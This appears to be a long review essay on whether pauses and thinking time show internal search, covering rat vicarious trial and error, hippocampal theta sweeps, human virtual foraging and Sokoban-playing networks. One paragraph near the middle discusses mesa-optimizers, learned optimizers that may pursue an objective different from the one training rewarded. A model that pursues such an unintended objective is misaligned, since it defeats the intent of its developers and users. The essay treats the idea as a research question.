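# Hesitation and Thinking Time as Evidence of Internal Search in Animals and Neural Networks

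## The argument from a pause to a search

Animals, people and artificial neural networks take longer on some problems than on others. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists use that time as evidence about the process that produces the answer, largely because the time is far easier to measure than the process. One common inference is that a system that hesitates before it acts is searching internally, trying out possible actions and comparing where they lead.

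A rat running through a maze sometimes stops at a fork and turns its head towards one arm and then the other before choosing one. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error (VTE). Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) studied a similar pause in a neural network. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, they trained the network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. After training, they blocked its moves for up to ten extra computing steps at the start of a level, leaving the puzzle unchanged. Its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, so it solved some levels only with the extra steps. Guez and colleagues compare those steps to extra search time, and many researchers have interpreted the rat's pause the same way. Whether the delay supports that interpretation depends on what counts as a search.

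### Terms, in a maze with four ends

Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* uses a small maze that is helpful for defining terms. A rat starts at a fork, each arm leads to a second fork, and the four ends hold rewards of 5, 0, 0 and 1. Suppose turning left twice leads to the 5 and turning right twice leads to the 1.

The *depth* of this problem is two, because the rat has to look two turns ahead to solve it. Its *branching factor*, the number of options at each step, is also two. A problem with branching factor b and depth d has b^d possible routes. This maze therefore has four, while a maze with ten two-way forks in a row has 1,024 and one with ten three-way forks has 59,049. *Latency* is the time between the presentation of the problem (here, the rat's arrival at the first fork) and the response. For a network, latency is measured in computing steps instead of seconds.

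A *search* generates several possible plans, predicts their outcomes and uses those predictions to choose among them. The searching rat represents left-left, left-right and the other two routes, predicts rewards of 5, 0, 0 and 1, and goes left. A rat with a *cached response* also goes left, but only because going left was rewarded before. It doesn't predict outcomes at the time of choice. The two rats behave identically until the value of the reward changes. Suppose the 5 is cheese, and both rats are fed cheese until they want no more. The searching rat now predicts that the reward on the left will be worthless and turns right, while the other still goes left. Daw describes both results in real rats pressing levers for food. Overtrained rats sometimes keep working for food they don't currently want, while under other conditions rats adjust.

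A *plan* is a represented sequence of future actions, such as "left, left". A rat can have a plan without having searched for one, since it may have memorized the sequence earlier and recalled it on arrival. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define the two separately in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can predict its coming actions from its internal state, and if editing that state changes the actions to match. To search, the network must also evaluate the predicted outcomes of rival plans, whole or partial, and select the plan with the highest value. They found that a network of Guez and colleagues' design causally represents a plan, but they found no sign that it assigns values to rival plans, and they concluded with low confidence that it does not search.

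Searching and retrieving are less distinct than the example of the two cheese-fed rats suggests. Daw points out that a system can look one fork ahead and then use a stored estimate of what the next fork is worth. A rat that did this would be searching to depth one, so it would respond to changes near the start of the maze but miss changes at the ends.

Search can also be serial or parallel. In *serial processing*, the rat's brain would follow one route to its end, return to the first fork and follow the next. If each imagined turn takes one unit of time, four routes of two turns take eight units. In *parallel processing*, it would advance along all the routes together and finish in two. At a depth of ten turns, the serial search takes 10,240 units and the parallel search takes 10. Daw sketches how a brain might search in parallel, with one neuron for each pairing of a place with an action.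 The neurons would be wired according to which place leads to which, so that the whole network settles on all the values at once. That could work for a small maze, but no brain has a neuron for every chess position, and Daw thinks some serial processing is probably inevitable for problems that large. In the maze, though, both methods take longer as depth grows, so a rising latency does not by itself show that the search is serial.

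### Four premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. The system takes longer on some problems than on others.
2. Internal processing that bears on the choice fills the extra time.
3. That processing takes candidates one at a time.
4. The candidates are courses of action, and the system predicts and compares their outcomes.

Therefore the system carries out a serial internal search.

Measuring pauses can establish only the first premise. Equal pauses on easy and hard problems would refute it, as would differences that depend on the animal's tiredness or the length of its run rather than on the problem. The Sokoban experiment tests the next premise, because Guez and colleagues imposed the extra steps on the network and measured whether performance improved.

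A rat may pause for reasons unrelated to its choice, such as recovering its footing or losing interest in the food. If an experimenter hurries the rat, or disrupts the brain activity that accompanies the pause, and its choices stay just as good, premise 2 is false for that rat. The equivalent result for a network is that extra computation steps don't improve its performance. Guez and colleagues found this in a simpler recurrent network, a fully connected LSTM, on the same puzzles. An improvement would show that the added computation helps, but not what kind of computation it is.

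Evidence that several candidates are processed at once would refute the claim that they are processed one at a time. Brain recordings might show activity for both arms of a fork building up simultaneously. Latency might also stay flat as the fork grows from two arms to six at the same depth, although a serial search that ignored most of the arms could produce the same result. Rising latency wouldn't show that the search is serial, since some parallel models predict the same times as serial ones. If the claim is false, a system that predicts and compares outcomes is still searching in parallel, but there is no longer the same reason to expect latency to rise with the number of candidates.

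Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. A rat at a fork could be processing smells, glimpses of a landmark, and memories of which arm led to a reward last time, one by one, but none of these is a route with a predicted end. The cheese test applies here too, since a rat that pauses for a long time and still heads for food it no longer wants did not spend the pause comparing what the ends are now worth. In a network, the corresponding evidence against the premise is a failure to find any internal quantity that tracks the worth of rival plans. That failure is not conclusive, because the quantity may exist in a form that the investigators' tools missed. Taufeeque and colleagues allow that their network might search with a different heuristic from the ones they looked for.

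### A lookup table with a timer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that provides a clean test case, though he designed it for another purpose. The machine holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up each reply in a list of all the sensible conversations that fit into an hour. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and uses it to argue that two systems can match in everything they do and would do while their internal processing differs completely.

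McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, noted that a table-lookup program would need a clock to pass the test. A person will probably take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both at the same speed would reveal that the program isn't human. McDermott therefore stores a time in milliseconds for each character of every answer, and the program prints the characters on that schedule.

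The table takes longer on harder problems, so premise 1 is true of it. But the extra time is a timed delay, and the table has no candidates to consider, so the other three premises are false, and so is the conclusion. More orderly latencies would not make them true. If the table stored mazes with a delay of exactly one second per fork, its latency would increase more linearly with depth than any rat's.

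Removing the timer distinguishes this table from the Sokoban network, because the table's answers stay as good as before, while the network does worse without its extra steps. Guez and colleagues took what they call a "behaviourist" approach, judging planning by a system's behaviour rather than its inner workings. Their three criteria are generalization to new situations, learning from little data, and good use of additional thinking time. The simple timed table fails the third, but a bigger table could pass it. Block's construction covers any stimulus, including a deadline, so the table could list a poorer answer for each earlier cut-off, and no set of behavioural tests can exclude every such table in principle.

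In practice, such lookup tables are too large. McDermott puts the numbers involved at 10^100 and up, whereas the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million adjustable parameters and solves levels that were not in its training set. The table is therefore useless as a hypothesis about rats or Sokoban players, but it does show that search cannot be deduced from latency. A serious rival explanation must propose a mechanism that is small enough to fit inside the system and still produces the delays.

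McDermott does not accept Block's verdict. He argues that the table could be an "optimized" version of a program that models a mind, with all the work done in advance by automatic rules rather than by programmers inventing replies. The stored delays could then be records of how long the original program took. In that case they would carry information about a search, but one that ended before anyone asked the question. McDermott takes this as a reason not to dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand. At the time of choice, however, the table still only retrieves. Something similar but less exotic quite likely happens in animals, as Daw describes systems that store the results of earlier searches and reuse them.

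Whether a trained network searches for its answers or looks them up matters because a search might be aimed at an unintended objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. The definition depends on internal structure, not behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. On their account, a model that learns the correct output for every input separately can never be an optimizer, however long it takes to respond. They call a trained network that is an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and their concern is that its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. An agent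 trained in mazes where every door is red might end up seeking red things instead of doors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this could happen in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one trained to predict the next word. Evidence of search, whether serial or parallel, therefore bears on whether a network is an optimizer, but the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about the coherent pursuit of an objective, and they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for it. They also expect that penalizing slow computation during training should favour ready-made heuristics over search at the moment of choice.

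### How much a delay should count

If latency cannot prove a search, it can still be evidence for one, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Take some observation E, and compare search with one rival explanation:

odds after E = odds before E × (probability of E under search ÷ probability of E under the rival)

The figures below are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose a delay on hard problems has probability 0.9 if the system searches and 0.8 if the rival explanation is true. The delay then favours search by about 1.1 to 1, which should move someone who began at even odds to 53%. Suppose instead that a more specific pattern of delays has probability 0.6 under search and 0.05 under the rival explanation. The pattern favours search by 12 to 1, which should move the same person from even odds to 92%. Under search, the pattern is less likely than the plain delay, but it is far better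 evidence because it is so unlikely under the rival explanation.

Repeating the observation does not make the weak evidence strong. If a hundred rats pause at a fork, the odds are not multiplied by 1.125 a hundred times, because once a few have paused, both explanations predict that the next one will. More rats make premise 1 more secure but do not affect the other three premises. A strong likelihood ratio applies only to the rival explanation used to calculate it. If the particular pattern has probability 0.5 under parallel processing, it favours serial search over parallel processing by only 1.2 to 1, however strongly it favours serial search over the first rival.

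Published interpretations of hesitation often rest on the weaker sort of evidence. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people moved through a virtual environment and accepted or skipped a series of offers. When accepting and skipping were about equally attractive, they took longer, paused longer and turned further from side to side. The study links such slowness, in rodents as in people, to deliberation "involving a search through potential future states". The results fit that account, but closeness in value would slow almost any process that compares two options, including one that never looks ahead. The slowness is therefore probably not much more likely with a search than without one.

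Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012), in *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, take a more promising approach. They list three explanations that psychologists have given for VTE since the 1930s: the rat is exploring, it is resolving a conflict between options, or it is searching and evaluating. All three predict a pause, so counting pauses cannot distinguish them, but they predict pauses at different stages of a task. Exploration should be most common while the maze is new, and conflict should last as long as the arms stay closely matched. The rat can search only once it knows the maze well enough to predict where each arm leads.

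## Vicarious trial and error: what rats do at choice points

To test those predictions, Papale and colleagues had to recognize VTE from movement alone, by the rat's pause at the fork and the turning of its head from arm to arm. This description deliberately leaves out planning so that researchers can test whether rats search during VTE instead of assuming it by definition.

The back-and-forth turning distinguishes VTE from other delays. A rat that ambles through a fork or stops there to scratch is slow but isn't looking back and forth between the options, and a rat that freezes in fear holds its head still. A rat exploring a new maze does look around, but it also walks into the arms to find out what they contain, whereas in VTE it looks without entering. Researchers don't always apply the full definition. *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, a study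 of three rats, counted a trial as possible VTE whenever the animal's speed near the choice point fell below 5 cm/s. This rule picked out 15 of 236 correct trials, but it would also count a rat that slowed down and looked straight ahead. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, a study of people in a virtual town, used a stricter rule that required the person to stop and turn by more than 10 degrees per frame.

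### The name, and Tolman's inference

The psychologist Robert Yerkes had noticed such hesitations by 1907. Evelyn Gentry wrote her master's thesis on them in 1930, and the following year she and Karl Muenzinger published on them under the name "vicarious trial and error" (VTE). In ordinary trial and error, a rat enters an arm and finds out what is there. According to Miles (2023), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal regulation of flexible decision updating during memory-guided learning*, they thought the hesitating rat makes the trial in imagination instead. The name therefore implies a theory that is not part of the definition. Muenzinger surveyed the behaviour again in 1938. The early work found that VTE was more common during learning and in rats that learned efficiently.

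In 1926, Edward Tolman compared hesitation at a choice point to conscious awareness, which he thought required an animal to represent the results of an act early enough to influence whether it acted. He adopted Muenzinger's term for this hesitation, vicarious trial and error (VTE), in 1938. Ten years later, in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, he used VTE to argue that a rat learns "something like a field map of the environment" and consults it before responding.

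Tolman's opponents held that a stimulus triggers a response and that learning consists of strengthening the connection between them, so a rat wavers at a fork because the sight of each arm pulls it that way. Tolman objected that the amount of vicarious trial and error (VTE) could change while the stimuli stayed the same, so the rat could not be passively reacting to them. This objection is weaker than it looks because learning also changes the strength of the connections. A stimulus-response theorist can say that the rat wavers while the two pulls are nearly equal and stops when one becomes clearly stronger. Kenneth Spence and Gordon Bower later developed the stimulus-response account by treating the head turn itself as a conditioned response to cues associated with reward.

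### Counting turns and adding up angles

The older way to score VTE is to watch the rat and count how often it turns from one option to another. Observers can also judge whether or not each pass shows VTE. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* (2021), Miles, Kidder and colleagues had four trained raters do this for rats that earned a pellet by alternating between two arms. They counted a path as VTE if the rat looked at least once towards the arm it didn't choose. The raters agreed on more than 90% of trials in each session. Excluding ties left 828 paths, of which 142 were VTE.

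The automatic method starts from an overhead video that tracks the rat's head. Let dx and dy be the changes in head position from one frame to the next. Then

φ = arctan2(dy, dx)

IdPhi = Σ |φ(t) − φ(t−1)|

Arctan2 converts the two changes into an angle, φ, which is the direction the head is moving. IdPhi adds up the absolute values of the changes in φ over the pass through the choice point, so a left turn doesn't cancel a right turn.

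Take two invented paths, with 90° meaning straight up the stem of a T-maze and 180° meaning left. Both rats end up going left.

| Path | Successive headings | Changes added up | IdPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90°, 110°, 140°, 180° | 20 + 30 + 40 | 90° |
| Hesitant | 90°, 40°, 140°, 60°, 180° | 50 + 100 + 80 + 120 | 350° |

The standardized score, zIdPhi, is the number of standard deviations a lap falls above or below that session's average. If the average is 150° and the standard deviation is 80°, the direct path scores −0.75 and the hesitant one +2.5.

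The IdPhi formula does not include time, so it can in principle distinguish VTE from slowness. A rat on the direct path could stand motionless for five seconds and still score 90°. In practice, a rat that stays longer has more time to move its head, and Papale and colleagues found that zIdPhi rose with the length of the pause. The score also does not measure what the rat is looking at. A rat that spun through a full circle before going left would score 450° even if it had not compared the options. Because zIdPhi averages zero in every session, it can show which laps had more turning than usual but not whether one rat does more VTE than another.

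Paths that the raters called VTE had zIdPhi scores about 0.7 of a standard deviation higher, on average, than the other paths, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them reliably. Miles and colleagues did better by training a classifier on several features, including the duration of the pass and the shape of the path. On test sets with equal numbers of each kind, their best classifier found 79% of the VTE paths, and 92% of the paths it labelled VTE were correctly labelled. Real sessions contain a much larger share of ordinary passes, so at the same error rates about three in ten of its VTE labels would be wrong across all 828 paths. A claim that VTE "rose" on some lap therefore usually describes a shift in an average, with many individual laps misclassified in both directions.

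### When rats hesitate

*The hippocampus and exploration* (Johnson, Varberg and colleagues, 2012) describes three phases of VTE in rats that Tolman trained to choose between doors of different colours. The rats showed little VTE at first, a lot while they were learning which door led to food, and none once they chose correctly almost every time. VTE returns if the rules of a task change.

A search account can explain this curve, because a new rat has no outcomes to predict, a half-trained rat has outcomes to compare, and a well-trained rat can use a cached response. But two competing pulls would produce the same curve if they were weak at first, then both strong, then unequal. Later work on reward that moves around is harder for a search account to explain. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) found that rats did more VTE before they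 had located the food than on repeated trials afterwards. A rat that hasn't yet located the food may know where it has been before, but can't confidently predict where it is now.

Papale and colleagues designed a delay-discounting task to separate the explanations by their timing. One arm of a T-maze gave one pellet after one second. The other gave three pellets after a delay that started anywhere between 1 and 30 seconds. This delay grew by a second each time the rat took the larger reward and shrank by a second each time it took the smaller one. A rat could therefore change the delay by repeatedly choosing the same side, or hold it steady by alternating. Eleven rats ran up to 100 laps a session. They typically sampled both sides, adjusted the delay towards a level they would tolerate (7.4 seconds on average), and then alternated to keep it there.

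VTE declined gradually over the first 30 laps or so. If the rats had only been exploring, it should have dropped sharply once they had sampled both sides, and it should not have returned later in the session when a rat took the same side twice in a row. VTE was also less common when the two sides were about equally attractive, whereas a simple contest between values predicts a peak there. It increased with the delay to food, which is evidence against conditioned orienting, because cues usually lose their power as the wait lengthens. The best predictor of VTE was whether the rat was about to repeat its last turn. Rats turned their heads more on these adjustment laps than on alternating laps at every stage of the session, and most when a single adjustment lap interrupted a run of alternation.

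Papale and colleagues report that lap type accounts for 31% of the variance in zIdPhi, lap number for 15% and delay for 9%, but these shares appear to be too high. The usual conversion for their test divides the test statistic by the number of laps, which gives 9% for lap type (2,519 divided by about 26,700), about 2% for lap number and about 1% for delay. Lap type still accounts for the most variance of the three, but roughly nine-tenths of the variance has some other source.

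They conclude that their results best fit a search. The results count against the rival explanations they tested, but an interrupted routine would also fit. Rats naturally alternate between arms, so they depart from their default when they repeat a turn, and they may turn their heads when this happens without comparing outcomes.

In another foraging task, Restaurant Row, closeness in value does matter. A rat or mouse runs around a square track with a feeder at each corner, each with a different flavour of food. When it reaches a feeder, it learns how long it would have to wait, then stays or moves on. Researchers use many of these choices to estimate the longest wait the animal will usually accept for each flavour. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* recounts that rats and mice both show the most VTE when the wait is close to that limit,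 and that mice that show more VTE are more likely to skip a poor offer.

The results from the two tasks are compatible. In Restaurant Row, the wait varies from offer to offer, so a close choice requires a new decision. In the delay-discounting maze, the rat makes its own adjustments until it reaches the point of indifference, and can then alternate without deciding anything. Papale and colleagues give a similar explanation for why people look back and forth when choosing between equally liked snacks, while the rats in their study did not.

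### Two forks in a row

Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, built a maze with two forks, one after the other. A left turn at the first fork led to one set of sounds and pictures at the second on 80% of laps, and to a different set on the other 20%. A right turn reversed these odds. The rat could tell from these cues which pair of waiting times applied, and those times drifted between 1 and 30 seconds over the session. Seven rats ran 26,481 laps in 357 sessions.

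The unusual laps help distinguish prediction from habit. Suppose a rat turns left, meets the cues that normally follow a right turn, and gets its food quickly. Habit would favour turning left again, whereas a rat that uses the odds would turn right, because a right turn is more likely to lead to the same cues. A mixture of the two strategies fitted the rats' choices better than either did alone. However, Hasz and Redish gave the two strategies the same relative weight on every lap, so the fit cannot show that the rats looked ahead on the laps when they hesitated.

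At the first fork, VTE decreased in all seven rats as they repeated the same pair of turns, with a median correlation of −0.205. (The abstract originally said "increased", which Hasz and Redish corrected in a *Corrigendum* (2018).) At the second fork, VTE did not clearly decline, but it rose after an unexpected set of cues, by only about 0.08 of the standard deviation between laps. Hasz and Redish think that hesitation at the first fork mostly reflects deliberation, while hesitation at the second often begins when a surprise interrupts a routine.

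They also suggest that rats deliberate for whole laps at a time, because VTE at one fork was correlated with VTE at the other. But the median correlation was 0.02, and it was significant in only two individual rats, so this is very weak evidence.

In both mazes, rats hesitated when they left their routine or had not yet settled into one. The routine was alternating in the delay-discounting maze and repeating in this one, so rats hesitated more when they repeated a turn in the first maze and less when they did so in the second. This pattern describes well when VTE happens, and it is compatible with search, because a rat might leave its routine after working out that another option was better. It is equally compatible with a rat that loses its routine first and then looks around for a cue.

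### People at a screen

Human versions of Restaurant Row replaced the feeders with either four virtual movie screens, which showed short clips of things like kittens and bicycle accidents, or dispensers of real candy. In most versions, people turned about 90 degrees one way to accept an offer and 90 degrees the other way to skip it, so a reversal on screen resembles a rat's turn from arm to arm. Of the participants, 326 received at least 40 offers.

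People turned and paused more over close calls, and also when they went against their own thresholds, for instance by accepting a wait they would normally refuse. If VTE simply improved decisions, it should have accompanied choices that matched their preferences. The study's interpretation is that people were deliberating while overriding a preference, but the extra movement could also reflect confusion, or a threshold that had shifted since the earlier offers. People paused less when they met a poor offer just after passing up a good one, although they had an obvious reason to think again.

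The same article describes an experiment by Santos-Pata and Verschure that found more VTE-like head movements early in learning a virtual maze, particularly at an early fork where mistakes had worse consequences. This resembles the pattern in rats. However, people turn the view on a screen with a controller, and video-game experience may affect how much they turn it. The Movie Row researchers did not measure that experience, and they suggest it as a possible reason for the differences they found between men and women.

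### Did VTE begin with early mammals?

*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) proposes that vicarious trial and error (VTE) evolved in the first mammals, for three reasons. Rodents, monkeys and people all show VTE or something like it, which suggests that they inherited it from a common ancestor. Nobody has reported it in other vertebrates. It also would have been useful to the first mammals, which were probably small, nocturnal insect-eaters living in trees, where a wrong turn along a branch is hard to reverse.

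The hypothesis depends mostly on its second part, which has almost no evidence to support it. The article's author calls the hypothesis tentative because he or she knows of no published study that has tested for VTE outside mammals. Without such tests, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that other animals lack VTE. Birds may be an exception, since some plan their foraging routes, but the author argues that bird brains have changed too much to stand in for the brain of the ancestor they share with mammals.

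The evidence within mammals is also less uniform than the claim requires. Much of the primate evidence concerns eye movements back and forth between objects. These might share an origin with a rat's head turns, or they might just be what any animal with movable eyes does when two objects interest it. An animal that can see both options at once may not need to turn its head, however carefully it compares them. To estimate when the behaviour evolved, researchers would have to give lizards, turtles and fish comparable choices and score them by the same rule. Even then, an animal that didn't turn its head might still be planning.

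### What the turning can support

Some findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that VTE measures how hard an animal is thinking. Tolman reported in 1948 that rats learning to tell white from black did more VTE than rats learning to tell white from grey, although black and white is the easier pair. He suggested that a rat must first discover what the task is, and that it does so sooner with an easy pair. Once rats had learned the task, a harder pair brought VTE back. His explanation is plausible, but it means that greater difficulty can either increase or decrease VTE, depending on what the rat already knows. Schrier and Povar, cited by Papale and colleagues, found that monkeys' back-and-forth glances faded with training, much like VTE in rats, but were unrelated to how fast the monkeys learned. They concluded from this that the glances did not cause the learning.

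Robots and simulated animals can also show VTE that rises and falls over training. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* examined whether VTE could emerge from the interaction of a body with its surroundings, and some of its robots turned back and forth often at first and less later on. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* used a model in which gathering information has value. Its simulated rat hesitated until it was sure which arm held the reward, then hesitated again when the reward moved. The rise and fall therefore does not identify the process behind VTE.

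The order of a rat's head turns during VTE is poor evidence that the rat considers its options one at a time. A rat can't point its head both ways at once, so it would have to look left and then right even if its brain weighed both arms together throughout. The order also doesn't indicate whether the rat is predicting what lies at the end of an arm or just looking at the entrance.

Behavioural evidence firmly shows that rats take longer on some choices than on others, and it links the extra time to new rules, close offers and broken routines. In mice, VTE is correlated with skipping poor offers, which hints that the time is useful. Hesitation may improve the choice, or attentive mice may both hesitate and choose well. Miles adds that VTE and deliberation can each occur without the other. Identifying the laps on which an animal deliberates therefore requires evidence of what its brain represents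 during the pause, such as the theta sweeps that researchers have recorded from the hippocampus, rather than a more accurate count of head turns.

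## What the hippocampus represents while a rat hesitates

Tolman could observe only a hesitating rat's behavior. Neuroscientists can now record from hundreds of a rat's neurons at once and estimate, many times a second, which place those neurons represent. Sometimes it is a place the rat has not yet reached, such as the far end of a maze arm. These recordings are the best available evidence on whether a pausing rat is considering courses of action and whether it considers them one at a time.

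### Decoding a position

The hippocampus is a part of the brain that rats and people need for remembering places and events. Many of its neurons are *place cells*. Each one fires mostly when the animal is in one area, its place field, so one cell might fire at a fork in a maze and another halfway down the left arm. While a rat moves around, activity across the hippocampus rises and falls between 6 and 12 times a second, a pattern called the *theta rhythm*.

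Within each theta cycle, place cells tend to fire in order. Cells with fields at or just behind the rat fire first, and those with fields further away fire later. The position they represent moves outwards from the rat in roughly an eighth of a second, then starts again from the rat's current location in the next cycle. Each of these outward movements is called a *theta sweep*.

To find sweeps, researchers first measure every cell's average firing rate at every location. They then take a short slice of the recording and calculate how probable its spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire) would be at each location. If the cells fire independently and every location starts out equally likely, then

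P(x | spikes) ∝ Π (fᵢ(x)·Δt)^sᵢ × exp(−Δt·Σ fᵢ(x))

Here x is a location, fᵢ(x) is the average firing rate of cell i at that location, sᵢ is the number of spikes the cell fired in the slice, and Δt is the length of the slice. The decoded position is the x with the highest probability.

Suppose there are only two cells and two locations. Cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm and once a second in the right arm, and cell B does the reverse. In a 20-millisecond window, A fires once and B doesn't fire. The exponential term is the same for both arms, so the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the left arm, a probability of about 95%. If the rat is standing at the fork at that moment, its hippocampus appears to be representing the left arm rather than the rat's actual location.

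The method always produces a best location, even if the spikes are mostly noise. It can produce only locations for which the researchers have firing rates, usually places the rat has visited. Its estimates also rest on few spikes when the time slices are short. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a typical error of 13 cm with 200-millisecond slices, but the slices they used for sweeps lasted only 14 to 28 milliseconds. A single sweep is therefore weak evidence, so researchers rely on averages over thousands.

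### Down one arm, then the other

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, recorded place cells while rats ran through a maze with several T-junctions. At the junction where a wrong turn had the worst consequences, rats sometimes showed vicarious trial and error (VTE). During these pauses, the position decoded from the cells' activity moved ahead of the rat along one arm, then the other. Bett and colleagues describe the cells as briefly representing possible future routes.

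This is much stronger evidence of a search than a count of head turns. The represented position moved while the rat stayed at the junction, so the hippocampus was doing something relevant to the choice during the pause. It also represented the arms one at a time, as serial processing requires. But a search also requires predicting what lies at the end of each arm and comparing the predictions. And if the hippocampus simply represents whatever the rat is facing, the order of the arms only reflects the order of the head turns.

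Van der Meer and Redish (2009) looked for a prediction of reward in the ventral striatum, which receives input from the hippocampus and responds to reward. In *Covert Expectation-of-Reward in Rat Ventral Striatum at Decision Points*, they found cells that fired both when a rat reached its food and at the junction, before the rat had chosen. This signal disappeared as the rats' behaviour became automatic, much as VTE does.

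Evaluating imagined outcomes would probably produce activity like this. However, van der Meer and Redish did not record the hippocampus at the same time, so they could not check whether the reward cells fired more after a sweep towards the better arm. A rat that was just looking forward to food might show the same activity without assigning a value to either arm. The prefrontal cortex is another possible site of evaluation. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports theta sequences there that were about as common as those in the hippocampus. This shows that both regions represent routes with theta sequences, but not that either region compares the routes.

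### Alternation with nothing to choose

Kay and colleagues (2020) found a similar alternation in rats that weren't pausing. As the rats ran towards the fork of a T-maze, successive theta cycles often represented the left arm, then the right, then the left again. If the hippocampus can represent both options while the rat is running, it doesn't need a pause to do so. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) point out in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* that the sweeps also failed to predict which arm the rat would take. The rat could still be searching, since a rat that weighs two arms fairly would represent both, but the case for a search depends on the alternation being related to the choice.

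*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on that connection. The researchers recorded from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, and from the neighbouring parasubiculum. The entorhinal cortex contains *grid cells*, each of which fires at many locations in a regular hexagonal pattern. Sixteen rats searched an open box for scattered crumbs, with no paths to choose between. Their grid cells nevertheless produced sweeps that alternated between the left and right of the head, at an average angle of 24 degrees. The direction switched back and forth in 80% of runs of three successive sweeps, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the order. Place cells showed the same pattern about 20 milliseconds later, which suggests that the hippocampus inherits it.

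Sweeps also reached places the rats had never visited. They extended over the edge of a raised track into empty space, and past the high, opaque walls of the box. The ordinary decoder could not have identified these locations, so Vollan and colleagues used the grid cells' firing patterns from an earlier session in the open, along with a model that infers positions beyond the track from the firing itself. A rat has no experience of the empty space beside a track and no way of going there, so it is hard to see such a sweep as a candidate action with a predicted reward.

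The alternation continued in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. In nine rats, the direction signal that steers the sweeps switched sides in 70% of runs of three, compared with 50% by chance. The signal did not alternate in slow-wave sleep, when the theta rhythm is absent.

Vollan and colleagues suggest that alternation is an efficient way to cover nearby space. They simulated an agent that aimed each sweep where it would overlap least with recent ones. Without any instruction to alternate, the agent settled into alternating sweeps about 33 degrees to either side of its path. Marshall, Ji and Burgess (2025) propose that the sweeps help the hippocampus learn how places connect. Both are reasons for a brain to scan its surroundings constantly, even when it has no decision to make. This scanning is a search in the everyday sense of looking around, but it doesn't involve comparing plans.

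The older maze results might even be a product of the decoder. Suppose a rat's grid cells sweep diagonally to the left, off the track, as it runs up the stem of a T-maze. A decoder limited to positions on the track returns the nearest match, which may be the left arm. Nakano and colleagues simulated sweeps that ignored the shape of the maze and ran in straight lines, 20 degrees to the left or right. The decoded positions still appeared to run up the stem and turn alternately into each arm.

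They then reanalysed recordings that Vollan and colleagues had made in an M-shaped maze, where a rat had to visit the left and right arms alternately. Its hippocampal sweeps alternated at the fork, but also on the way back, when the correct turn was always the same, and at outer corners, where the track went only one way. In each case, the matching entorhinal activity came first, by about 35 milliseconds at the fork. These results come from a single rat and need repeating, but the same pattern at a fork and at a forced turn is what we would expect if the sweeps followed a fixed rhythm.

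Alternation at a fork is now much weaker evidence that a rat is comparing the arms, because it is about as likely if the rat's entorhinal cortex alternates all the time. Nakano and colleagues propose distinguishing these explanations with an F-shaped maze, in which both arms are on the right of the stem. A fixed rhythm should still produce sweeps to the left and right, while a comparison should produce sweeps towards one right-hand arm and then the other. Even a fixed rhythm could help with planning if other brain areas used it when the rat reached a fork, so Nakano and colleagues also propose checking whether rats find the F-maze harder than the T-maze.

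### Sweeps towards a goal

Three studies published in July and August 2026 found that the sweeps are more flexible than this. According to *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026), the studies show that the brain sweeps from side to side by default and switches to targeted sweeps when the animal pursues a goal or focuses on something.

Yu and colleagues analysed recordings from the Honeycomb maze, a set of 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower separately. The rat has to reach an unmarked platform where it has learned to expect food. It waits on one platform for about ten seconds, often turning around on the spot, and then the experimenters raise two neighbouring platforms for it to choose between. At least one of them is closer to the goal, but the rat can rarely head straight for the goal. The task therefore separates three directions that coincide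 in most mazes: where the rat is facing, where it is moving and where the food is.

Yu and colleagues decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats. To measure how closely the sweeps agreed with each direction, they took the angle θ between each sweep and that direction and calculated

R = (1/N) × √[(Σ cos θ)² + (Σ sin θ)²]

where N is the number of sweeps. If all the sweeps lie at the same angle, R is 1. If equal numbers lie at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, R is 0. Sweeps clustered most tightly around the direction of the goal, less around the direction of movement and least around the direction of the head. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backwards, past its tail. Four of the rats later learned a new goal, and their sweeps then favoured the new location over the old one.

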